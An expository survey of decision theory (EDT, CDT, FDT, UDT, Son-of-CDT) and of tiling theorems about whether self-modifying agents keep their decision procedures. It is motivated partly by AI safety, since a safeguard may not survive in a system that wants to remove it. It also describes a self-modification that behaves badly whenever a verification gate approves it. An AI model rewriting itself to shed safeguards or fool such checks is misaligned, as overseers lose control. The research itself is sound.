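Yudkowsky and Soares arrive at similar recommendations by asking what depends on a decision. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behavior "subjunctively depends" on that function.

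Updateless and functional decision theory treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the result had been different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

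Newcomb's predictor is like the second calculator, because she uses a model of the agent's decision function to work out what it will return. Skyrms's smoking lesion problem contains a correlation of the other kind. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

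If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT assigns the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, so an EDT agent abstains. An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes here, because the lesion contains no model of its decision function. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives the same interpretation of FDT, on which making one's decision function output "smoking" doesn't change the lesion.

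Yudkowsky and Soares rely little on this case and advise philosophers to abandon it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion for an EDT agent to consider. Yudkowsky and Soares also give a simpler way to distinguish the case from Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent would want to bind itself in advance to take one box, but would see no reason to bind itself not to smoke.

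They write the three theories as follows, where *V* is utility and *x* is what the agent has observed:

- EDT: argmax<sub>a</sub> E(*V* | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)
- CDT: argmax<sub>a</sub> E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT: argmax<sub>a</sub> E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to some value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone. *P* stands for the agent's probabilities and *G* for a graph of what depends on what. CDT's graph includes only causal dependence, whereas FDT's also includes logical dependence.

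CDT sets the agent's physical act, whereas FDT sets the output of the decision function on input *x*, which changes both the act and every prediction of it. The formula for FDT can safely refer to FDT itself because a program can contain a variable that stands for its own output before computing that output's value.

After observing *x*, a CDT agent discards the possibilities in which *x* is false, whereas an FDT agent keeps them and uses *x* to decide which output to set.

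### Two full boxes

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows this second difference. As before, the predictor is 99% accurate, and she puts the million in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box after seeing that it is full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

With the million in view, CDT and EDT agents both take the extra $1,000, which is why they nearly always find box B empty.

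An FDT agent asks what would follow from each output of its decision function on the input "full". It also needs the probability *q* that it would take both boxes if it saw that box B was empty.

- If the output is "one box", the predictor gets this right with probability 0.99 and the agent collects $1,000,000. Otherwise box B is empty and the agent collects $1,000 with probability *q*. The total is $990,000 + $10 × *q*.
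- If the output is "both boxes", the predictor gets this right with probability 0.99, box B is empty, and the agent collects $1,000 with probability *q*. Otherwise box B is full and it collects $1,001,000. The total is $10,010 + $990 × *q*.

An agent that finds box B empty has no reason to leave the $1,000, so *q* is 1, and the totals are $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 when box B is full and $11,000 for taking it. The FDT agent therefore leaves it when box B is full. A Son-of-CDT agent would do the same if it had adopted its plan before the scan, but the FDT agent does not need to have adopted a plan in advance.

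Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that the agent seems to have forgotten what it can see. They say that when the agent imagines taking both boxes, it imagines a case in which it would probably have seen an empty box. The predictor had, in effect, run the agent's decision function to make its prediction, and at that time nothing had settled what the agent would see.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why the predictor must predict the agent's response to a full box. If she instead filled box B whenever she expected the agent to take only that box, without conditioning her prediction on what it saw, an agent could make any prediction false by resolving to take only box B if the million was missing and both boxes if it was there.

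Many people find it absurd to leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver will rescue someone from the desert only if she expects to receive $1,000 in town. She detects lies with 99% accuracy but can't enforce the agreement. Once in town, the traveller is in the same position as an agent facing two full boxes, and CDT and EDT both advise keeping the money. Yet many people think the rational traveller pays. Intuitions that change with the story are weak evidence, whether they favour taking the $1,000 or paying the driver. The traveller may seem obliged to pay because he owes the driver for saving his life, a debt that has no counterpart in Newcomb's problem.

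In the formula above, FDT selects an act for the current observation, as UDT 1.0 does. It has the same trouble with the red and green buttons because the two turns are different inputs to the decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a whole policy, as UDT 1.1 does, but use the simpler formula because it is easier to explain. They believe that the difference matters only when several agents are involved. It also matters in the button problem, because an agent with no memory of its first turn is close enough to being two agents.

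### Two changes to causal decision theory

FDT departs from CDT in two ways, and a theory could adopt either without the other. MacDermott and colleagues separate them using mechanised causal graphs. A mechanised graph takes an ordinary causal graph of a decision problem and gives each node an additional parent, which represents the mechanism that determines how the node behaves. For the agent's decision node *D*, this parent is the decision rule *R*, which specifies what the agent does after each observation. A predictor's forecast depends on *R*.

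The first change is to become updateless, which means evaluating *R* without conditioning on what the agent has observed, instead of evaluating *D* given that observation. Switching from *D* to *R* isn't enough if the agent still conditions on the observation. An agent that had already conditioned on a full box B would choose a rule that takes both boxes, because box B is full in every possibility it still considers.

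The second change concerns what counts as an effect of the agent's choice. Suppose two agents run the same source code. Under physical causation, varying *R* means altering how the code compiles on one agent's machine, so the other agent's rule stays the same. Varying *R* can instead mean that the same code would have compiled differently wherever it ran, in which case the other agent's rule changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph that uses this second meaning a logical-causal model.

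An agent can also use evidence instead of either kind of causation, which makes six theories. The last column of this table covers a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code.

| Theory | Updates on what it observes? | What links its choice to the outcome | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Yes | Evidence | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
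| CDT | Yes | Physical causation | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| Updateful FDT (closest to TDT) | Yes | Logical dependence | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | No | Evidence | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | No | Physical causation | One box | One box | Defects |
| FDT and UDT | No | Logical dependence | One box | One box | Cooperates |

Updateless CDT and updateful FDT show that the two changes are independent. An updateless CDT agent leaves the $1,000 when both boxes are full, because its rule is a physical cause of the prediction. But it defects against its twin, because its rule has no physical effect on the twin. An updateful FDT agent cooperates with its twin and takes both full boxes. Like the transparent boxes, the counterfactual mugging separates updateless agents, who pay, from updateful agents, who refuse.

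Son-of-CDT most resembles updateless CDT, since both judge policies by their physical effects. But if the predictor scanned the agent before the agent could have rewritten itself, a Son-of-CDT agent takes both boxes, while an updateless CDT agent takes only one. The graph for updateless CDT places the agent's rule upstream of the prediction regardless of when the predictor made it.

MacDermott and colleagues don't place TDT on their grid, and they knew of no earlier work on an updateful FDT. But TDT fits that description fairly well, since it tracks logical dependence and updates. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) traces TDT to the writer Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which says that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. A TDT agent that expects a counterfactual mugging has a reason to replace itself, because before the toss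 it expects paying to be worth $45 more than refusing.

How to classify UDT is less certain. The formulas from Demski and colleagues condition on a claim about the agent's policy, which makes them look like updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues think Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to class it with FDT because both theories seem to aim at the same kind of dependence. The smoking lesion is one of the few problems that could settle the classification. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, an explanation posted on LessWrong, concludes that a UDT agent would smoke, because it chooses its source code from scratch and discards the supposed correlation with the lesion. One reader replied that reframing the problem to get the correct answer seemed like cheating.

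### Imagining a different output

FDT and UDT require an agent to consider what would happen if its decision function returned a different output than it actually does. There is no accepted account of how to do this.

The difficulty is that a function's output on a given input is a matter of logic. If the agent's function returns "one box", there is no possible world in which it returns "both boxes" on the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 makes 7337. Philosophers call a conditional that supposes something impossible a counterpossible. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, due to David Lewis, all counterpossibles are trivially true. The theory therefore makes it true that the agent would get $1,000 if its function returned "both boxes", and also true that it would get $1 billion.

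Ordinary conditional probability doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that has worked out what it will do gives every other act a probability of zero, and there is no standard way to condition on something with zero probability. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but not reliable. In one example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent is nearly certain that it will take $1 instead of $100. It believes that it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disrupted its brain, in which case it would need a $1,000 check-up. Conditional on taking the $100, the agent therefore expects to need the check-up, so it takes the $1.

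Yudkowsky and Soares also considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. This doesn't help, because to get Newcomb's problem right, the agent would have to imagine the predictor's forecast changing too, and the forecast is about the function the agent actually has.

Their formula avoids the problem by taking the graph *G* as given. There are established methods for constructing causal graphs. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could, in principle, assign acts at random to similar agents and record the results. But no such experiment can show what would be different if a mathematical function had another value. They call this FDT's epistemic problem, because nobody can yet say how an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

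FDT's defenders consider the difficulty of reasoning from impossible suppositions technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although that supposition may well be contradictory. And if the world is deterministic, a CDT agent also imagines something physically impossible when it considers an act it won't perform. This is a good reply to the charge that FDT's suppositions make no sense, but it doesn't supply a method for working out their consequences. The mathematicians' case is also easier, because they don't yet know whether the conjecture is true.

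UDT has the same gap. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow estimates the consequences of each output, and called logical uncertainty an open problem. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning "does not yet exist". In 2025, Demski and colleagues still had no satisfactory version of UDT for agents that are uncertain about the results of computations. Logicians continue to work on counterpossibles, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026), but none of their systems has become an accepted part of either theory.

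The gap matters little in the standard problems, which stipulate that a twin runs the same program or that a predictor has an accurate model. It matters more when the agents are only partly alike. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. An FDT agent should vote if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine all vote if its own function returns "vote". If they all run FDT and know it, that chance is close to 100%. If they are ordinary people who reason somewhat as the agent does, neither theory provides a way to calculate it.

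## Can it be proved that an agent will keep its decision theory?

Nobody knows in general how an agent should estimate what would happen if it had a different policy. A proof that the agent will keep its decision theory can leave that question open and take the estimates as given. Demski and colleagues do so in *Understanding Trust*, which contains what they believe to be the first published tiling theorems for UDT.

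A property tiles if an agent that has it doesn't want to change it, so the property repeats over time like a tile across a floor. Demski and colleagues describe this as an earlier self trusting a later self, meaning that it could modify the later self in certain ways but doesn't prefer to. They want tiling results partly for AI safety, because a safeguard won't last in a system that wants to remove it. They also treat tiling as a test of rationality, which CDT fails in Newcomb's problem.

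### Agents that need proofs

Research on tiling began with agents that act only on what they can prove. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only after proving, in some formal system *T*, that the act is safe. Suppose this agent wants to build a successor that works the same way. It can't examine every act the successor will take, so it needs a general argument that those acts will be safe, because the successor will act only on proofs in *T* and whatever *T* proves to be safe is safe.

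The agent can't prove the second half of that argument. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* also proves φ. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) applies this theorem to policies that endorse themselves. Let φ be the claim that some disastrous act is safe. If the agent could prove that *T* is reliable about this act, it could also prove that the act is safe, and might then perform it.

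A consistent agent can't fully certify a successor that uses the same proof system. It can approve one with a weaker system, but that successor could approve only something weaker still. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists work on the subject going back to 2013. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) avoids the obstacle in a simple case. Payor's program proves that proofs of safety will exist later, instead of proving directly that it is safe. Payor expects the method to be brittle.

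In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested another way to avoid the problem. Demski and colleagues build on this. Their agents only have to expect at least as much utility from leaving a later self alone as from changing it, and never have to prove that it is reliable.

### Rewrites as parts of a policy

The theorems in *Understanding Trust* are about policies, with an agent's memories included in what it observes. A policy may include self-modifying acts, which force the agent to respond in fixed ways to certain observations. One such act can force any number of responses, so it can replace the whole policy, which has the same effect on behavior as installing a new decision theory.

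An agent can fake any act of self-modification by doing something that looks the same from the outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so, and no observer could tell the difference.

A policy's *effective policy* is the result of replacing each self-modifying act with its lookalike, writing the responses that the original act would have forced directly into the policy, and repeating until no self-modifying acts remain. Suppose the robot has its soldering iron at 7am and Newcomb's predictor will scan the robot at 8am. One policy is for the robot to rewire itself at 7am so that it will take only box B, and to take both boxes when they arrive. The rewiring overrides the second instruction, so the robot takes only box B. The effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself at 7am and take only box B when the boxes arrive.

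Demski and colleagues assume that every policy has exactly one effective policy. This excludes problems in which two modifications conflict and the result depends on which comes first, or in which modifications trigger one another forever. They also assume that modifications always work.

The main assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This makes the idea of a fair problem precise. In the example, the predictor must treat a robot that rewires itself the same as one that only pretends to, because both go on to take one box.

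### A short proof for UDT 1.1

UDT 1.1 chooses the policy π with the highest value of E<sub>p</sub>(*u* | π\* = π). Let π<sub>m</sub> be any policy that contains a self-modifying act, and let eff(π<sub>m</sub>) be its effective policy. Since eff(π<sub>m</sub>) contains no self-modifying acts, it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness:

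E<sub>p</sub>(*u* | π\* = π<sub>m</sub>) = E<sub>p</sub>(*u* | π\* = eff(π<sub>m</sub>))

For every policy that includes a rewrite, there is an equally good one without a rewrite, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. With a 99% accurate predictor, each of the robot's two policies has an expected value of $990,000.

The agent may still be indifferent to rewriting itself, so it might do so anyway. This does no harm by the agent's own standard, but a designer who wants a particular safeguard to survive needs more than indifference.

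Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying" for another reason. A UDT 1.1 agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so there is no later decision for the earlier self to trust. Repeating the calculation before each act wouldn't help, because the agent still wouldn't be reasoning about other versions of itself.

The proof fails to meet a requirement that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already proposed. Their Vingean Principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a tiling result must allow for an earlier self that can't predict what the later self will do. The earlier self must then base its trust on more abstract facts about the later self. Similarly, someone who hires a grandmaster to play a chess game because they can't work out the winning moves themselves can still reasonably expect the grandmaster to win.

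### Trusting a choice not yet made

UDT 1.0 fits the principle better, because it chooses each response separately while uncertain about the others. But it can get stuck in coordination traps such as the red and green buttons, and would then have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore needs an assumption that rules out these traps.

The simplest such assumption is Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each act it prescribes must also look at least as good, considered separately, as the act the agent would actually choose. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a rewrite after some observation. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the act the effective version prescribes after that observation must look at least as good as the rewrite. This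 act is not a rewrite, which contradicts the supposition that the agent strictly prefers a rewrite.

Demski and colleagues don't think much of this proof either. The agent trusts itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, and not because of anything about how it makes them. They therefore prove a second theorem for UDT 1.0, with five different assumptions:

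- Limited Self-Modification: a rewrite changes the response to exactly one observation. It can't change the response to the observation that prompted it, and it can't force another rewrite.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a rewrite is worth exactly as much as its lookalike would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent expects at least as much from "whatever response belongs to the best pair" as from the specific response that does belong to it.
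- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it may not know what that is.

The proof compares a rewrite available in the morning with the best ordinary act available then. Suppose the rewrite would force some response in the afternoon.

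1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as its lookalike combined with the forced response.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary morning act and an afternoon response.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary morning act combined with "whatever afternoon response belongs to the best pair".
4. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace that description with "whatever afternoon response looks best on its own".
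5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already takes it for granted that it will give that response, so the description adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary morning act.

The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary act. Demski and colleagues consider the result Vingean because the agent needs to know how it will decide, but not what it will do in the afternoon.

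They have doubts about several of the assumptions, and describe Faith in Joint Argmax as "rather strong". It requires an agent that doesn't know its future act to estimate the value of that act as highly as if it did. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and say the assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle.

The proof needs an assumption like this because an agent may not trust its later self. Suppose an agent will play chess in the afternoon. It values the best move it can already evaluate at 9, but values "whatever move I find best" at only 8 because it has less confidence in its own search. It would therefore expect to gain 1 by modifying itself now to play the move it has already evaluated.

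CDT can fail a similar requirement more severely. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, from 2018, describes a CDT agent that plays matching pennies against a powerful predictor. After every loss, the agent sees that the other side would have won, so it learns to choose at random and to expect a reward of 0.5 from each side. But it keeps losing, so "whichever side I choose" is worth about 0.

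The limits on rewriting are also severe. Demski and colleagues think that later theorems can relax Limited Self-Modification considerably, though not completely if the agent has to learn from experience. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because it can't observe all the consequences in a finite amount of time. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues devised a framework that permits such self-reference without contradiction, but it isn't computationally feasible.

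An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, uses a simpler form of Faith in Joint Argmax that concerns one response at a time, but it also requires that learning one response never change which other response is best. The red and green button case violates this requirement even when the agent's prior leads it to press green both times, because learning that its other self had pressed red would make red the better choice. The condition in the main version allows this case.

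### What the first proof needs

The proof for UDT 1.1 does not depend on how the agent calculates its expected utilities. Let V(π) be any score for policies. Suppose V(π) = V(eff(π)) for every policy π, and the agent follows the policy with the highest score. Then, for the same reason as before, any policy with a rewrite has a counterpart without one that has the same score.

Demski and colleagues apply the argument only to UDT, but V can also be EU<sub>t</sub>, the causal score that a CDT agent uses at its adoption time *t*. If this score depends only on a policy's effective policy, the CDT agent doesn't need a successor that will rewrite itself again later. The successor won't want to rewrite itself either. Accepting a later chance to do so is one of the acts that the agent could have included in its plan at *t*. The successor still judges policies by EU<sub>t</sub>, and no plan scores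 higher than the one it has. Son-of-CDT is therefore a fixed point in the same sense as UDT 1.1.

This is an inference from the proof and not a published theorem about Son-of-CDT, so its conditions deserve some care:

- The problem must be fair by causal standards. If two policies lead to the same outward behavior, installing either must have equally good effects.
- The successor must be able to carry out any of the policies it compares without rewriting itself.
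- The successor must keep the beliefs, utilities, causal model and adoption time that the agent used to score its plan.
- There must be a best policy. When Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of apple, there isn't one, because taking one more piece is always slightly better as long as the total remains finite.

The argument also has the same main weakness as the UDT 1.1 theorem, because the agent chooses the whole plan at once and has no later decision to trust. It does not cover a Son-of-CDT agent that works out its responses one at a time. Covering that agent would probably require causal counterparts of Faith in Joint Argmax and Action Coordination. Matching pennies gives some reason to doubt that the counterpart of Faith in Joint Argmax would hold if the predictor had scanned the agent before *t*.

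Ordinary CDT does not meet the third condition. At 7am, a robot running CDT scores pretending to rewire itself and then taking only box B as highly as really rewiring itself, as fairness requires. But it can't rely on itself to take only box B after pretending, because it will score its options again when the boxes arrive. If it could keep using its 7am score, it wouldn't need to rewire itself.

The agent's method of estimating the score also has to stay fixed. *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (Demski, writing as abramdemski, 2015) gives the example of Sandy, who ignores what she observes when she chooses a policy but keeps improving her estimates as she learns more mathematics. Omega will offer her bets at favorable odds on distant digits of pi only if it predicts that she will pay when she loses. Once Sandy learns the digit and finds she has lost, her improved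 estimates exclude the case in which she won, and paying looks like a pure loss. Omega foresees that she will refuse, so it never offers the bets. Sandy would do better to freeze her method of estimation, just as a CDT agent would do better to freeze its causal score.

Freezing different scores produces different stable agents. Suppose that a 99% accurate predictor scanned a Son-of-CDT agent at 6am, that the agent adopted its plan at 7am, and that at 8am someone offers to turn it into an FDT agent, which would make it take only box B. The agent declines because, by its 7am causal score, accepting wouldn't change what is in box B and would cost it $1,000.

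Suppose the same predictor scanned a UDT agent at 6am, and someone offers to replace its policy with the Son-of-CDT agent's. If it accepted, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. The UDT agent values accepting at $11,000 and declining at $990,000, so it also declines. Both agents know when the scan took place and how accurate the predictor is, and neither has made a mistake by its own standard.

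Stability therefore can't be what makes UDT better than Son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT is, "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems", and the same argument supports this claim if FDT selects whole policies and its suppositions respect fairness. But the argument also applies to an agent that chooses the policy with the lowest expected utility. Such an agent would ruin itself, and in a fair world it would see no advantage in becoming another kind of agent.

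### Worlds that pay for source code

No result of this kind could hold without a fairness assumption because, as Demski and colleagues observe, the environment could punish agents for tiling. They consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked in another direction, but unfair to punish it for running on a particular kind of processor or for being written in C++ instead of Python.

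Suppose a benefactor will read an agent's source code at noon and pay $1,000 if it contains the word "marmalade". At 11am, the agent can insert the word or only pretend to. Both policies produce the same outward behavior, but actually inserting the word earns $1,000 more. This violates Policy Fairness, Fine-Grained Fairness and the causal condition for Son-of-CDT. UDT agents of both kinds will strictly prefer to edit themselves, and so will a Son-of-CDT agent that adopted its plan before noon.

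Inserting a word in a comment would not change the agent's decision theory. But if the benefactor paid only for the exact code of an alphabetical reasoner, the agent would give up its decision theory too, as long as it expected to lose less than $1,000 by doing so.

Other unfair problems are harder to recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who takes the same act as a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent. The penalty depends only on acts, but Fiona always loses, while agents that follow other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to Fiona but don't know a principled way to turn it into an equivalent game that is unfair to someone else.

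If Fiona can rewrite herself before playing, whether the game satisfies Policy Fairness depends on how the copy works. If the copy reproduces everything she does, including any rewrite, the two will match whatever she chooses. Policy Fairness then holds, and Fiona has no reason to change, although she does worse than her rivals. If the copy only runs her original code on what she will observe during the game, she can leave "go left" in that code, rewrite herself to go right, and win. If she goes right without a rewrite, the copy goes right too, and she loses. These two policies have the same effective policy but different payoffs, so the game violates Policy Fairness and Fiona has a reason to rewrite herself.

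### Later results

*Understanding Trust* puts self-modifying acts in a separate class and assumes that they always work. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops that division and treats every act as having some chance, by the agent's own estimate, of disrupting the agent's computation (Demski, *Understanding Trust Project Update*, 2026). This is more realistic, since a machine can damage itself by accident, but Demski regards it as an incremental improvement. The paper grew out of a suggestion by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that communication between instances of UDT might lead to better theorems (abramdemski, 2025).

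*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption that Demski and colleagues had the most trouble with. It allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to an amount ε. The other steps of the proof don't magnify this error, so the proof now shows that no rewrite is better than the best ordinary act by more than ε. In the chess example, ε is 1, which is exactly what the agent would gain by hard-coding a move.

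The error may shrink if the agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from its rewards. Under certain conditions, the average error over all rounds tends to zero, and so does the average advantage of rewriting, though the agent might still prefer a rewrite on some occasions.

These conditions are demanding. Each rewrite still changes only one response, and fairness must still hold. In the version closest to the original theorem, the agent's beliefs about one response must also be independent of its other response, and a single response must be best whatever the other one is. An agent can avoid these last two requirements by committing to keep trying every combination of responses, though less and less often, but an agent that makes only one choice can't do this. The result also assumes that the agent and its successor share one system of estimates. What happens when the successor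 has its own is an open question.

Demski has since begun to study that kind of relationship with Anson Berns. *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026) describes their work on trust between logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve those probabilities over time. Demski has had the AI model Claude write the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At the time of writing, Demski had been discussing the work with Claude instead of reading the proofs or the theorem statements. Lean's checking guarantees that the proofs are correct, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem statements capture what researchers mean by trust.

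Other recent work examines whether an agent could test proposed modifications to itself one at a time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a "gate", a program that always finishes and either approves or rejects each modification. The paper proves that no such gate can approve all the good modifications and only those if the modifications can refer to the gate. For example, a modification could run the gate on itself, then behave badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either answer would be wrong.

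One way to avoid such limits is to accept less than certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a modification by its behavior over a limited number of simulated steps. A program can always check this, but the check doesn't show what happens after those steps. The tiling theorems for UDT don't conflict with the result about gates, because they assume the agent already has an estimate of what each rewrite is worth.

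## When do Son-of-CDT, UDT and FDT choose differently?

A Son-of-CDT agent and a UDT agent can each turn down the chance to become the other, because in some problems each expects the other's policy to cost it money. To see which problems these are, suppose that one agent ran CDT until 7am and then installed its successor, while two others have run UDT and FDT from the start. ("UDT" here means UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy.)

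The predictor in Newcomb's problem and the driver who reads the hitchhiker's face are each right 99% of the time. The twins get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega examines the agent at 8am. As before, it asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it gives $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads. Each payoff is the average that an observer who knew the agent's design would expect beforehand.

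| Problem | Son-of-CDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 8am | One box: $990,000 | One box: $990,000 | One box: $990,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 6am | Both boxes: $11,000 | One box: $990,000 | One box: $990,000 |
| Twin, copying at 8am | Cooperates: $1,000,000 | Cooperates: $1,000,000 | Cooperates: $1,000,000 |
| Twin, copying at 6am | Defects: $1,000 | Cooperates: $1,000,000 | Cooperates: $1,000,000 |
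| Parfit's hitchhiker, driver reads the face after 7am | Pays: −$10,990 | Pays: −$10,990 | Pays: −$10,990 |
| Counterfactual mugging, agent does not know the coin's result at 7am | Pays: $45 | Pays: $45 | Pays: $45 |
| Counterfactual mugging, agent knows the coin's result at 7am | Refuses: $0 | Pays: $45 | Probably pays: $45 |

Son-of-CDT differs from UDT in three of the seven rows. FDT matches UDT in all seven, but some of the FDT entries go beyond what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote.

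### Scans and copies from before 7am

A Son-of-CDT agent takes one box only if the scan comes after its 7am rewrite, because the rewrite can't affect an earlier scan. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, by CDT's own standards, agents should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in ongoing ones.

According to the table, the 6am scan leaves the Son-of-CDT agent $979,000 worse off than a UDT agent. At 7am the agent calculates that it is gaining $1,000, which is also correct, because it is comparing two policies for an agent that the predictor has already scanned.

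A Son-of-CDT agent can't escape this by building a new agent. *Son of CDT*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, points out that any agent it builds will inherit the same cutoff, which is the moment the original CDT agent first wrote its successor's code. Suppose that moment fell between 6am and 10am, and the Son-of-CDT agent builds a robot at noon. Two predictors use scans of the builder to predict what the robot will do. The robot takes one box from the predictor who scanned the builder at 10am, and both boxes from the one who scanned it at 6am.

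With twins, too, the successor cooperates if the copying comes after 7am and defects if it came before.

A UDT agent chooses one policy for both twins, whenever the copying took place. If it can't tell which twin is the original, a policy under which one cooperates and the other defects averages only $500,500, so the agent has both cooperate.

FDT's entry for the 6am twin needs an extra assumption. The published formula sets the decision function's output on one input at a time, but twins who have lived apart since 6am will have seen different things, so their moves are outputs of the same function on different inputs. The agent's graph of what depends on what determines whether one output varies with the other, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent could discover that graph.

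They do seem to intend such links. In one of their examples, an agent values getting fit at $1,000,000, which requires a few dozen visits to the gym, and values skipping any one visit at $1,000. A CDT agent skips every time, because going today will not make its later selves go. An FDT agent goes, because next week's decision is so similar that it expects to make both the same way. The agent's observations will have changed by next week, so this argument relies on the same link as the argument about the twins.

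An agent that adopts Son-of-CDT before the first visit also goes to the gym. Adopting "always go" causes every visit. If fitness takes forty visits, this policy is worth $1,000,000, while "always skip" is worth $40,000. An agent dealing only with its own future self therefore does as well with Son-of-CDT as with UDT, if it adopts its policy in time.

In Death in Damascus, an agent can lose a lot by adopting the policy too late. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death follows an appointment book that lists where people will be, based on perfect predictions from a past observation of the world. A man in Damascus values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo would cost him $1,000. For $1, he can buy a truly random coin, which would give him a 50% chance of evading Death.

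A CDT agent declines the coin because it holds Death's location fixed. It values tossing the coin at the average of staying and fleeing, minus $1, which is always less than the better of the two. If Death observed the world at 6am, Son-of-CDT declines the coin for the same reason and dies. If Death observed it at 8am, Death would have seen the agent's new policy. A policy of staying is then worth nothing and a policy of tossing the coin is worth $499,499, so Son-of-CDT buys the coin. UDT and FDT agents buy the coin in either case.

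### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if she expects to receive $1,000 in town. Here she judges this from the traveller's face, and being left behind costs the equivalent of $1,000,000. The two policies compare as follows:

- Pay in town: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Keep the money: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

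Paying is the better policy if the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%. An ordinary CDT agent would keep the money once in town and knows this, so it can't honestly promise to pay. But if it can rewrite itself before the driver looks at its face, it will commit its successor to paying, because this affects what she sees. The successor then pays in town, although by then paying has no effect on whether it gets the ride.

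A UDT agent pays because paying is the better policy by its prior. An FDT agent considers each output its decision function could give on the input "in town", and gets the same two figures. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem equivalent to the one with two full transparent boxes, and adding $1,001,000 to every outcome does give the same expected values as in that problem, $990,010 for paying and $11,000 for keeping the money.

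Now suppose the driver reads the agent's face at 6:30, and the agent can first rewrite itself at 7am, in the passenger seat. It installs a policy of keeping the money. A driver who can foresee the rewrite will leave nearly all such agents in the desert, so their average payoff is −$990,000.

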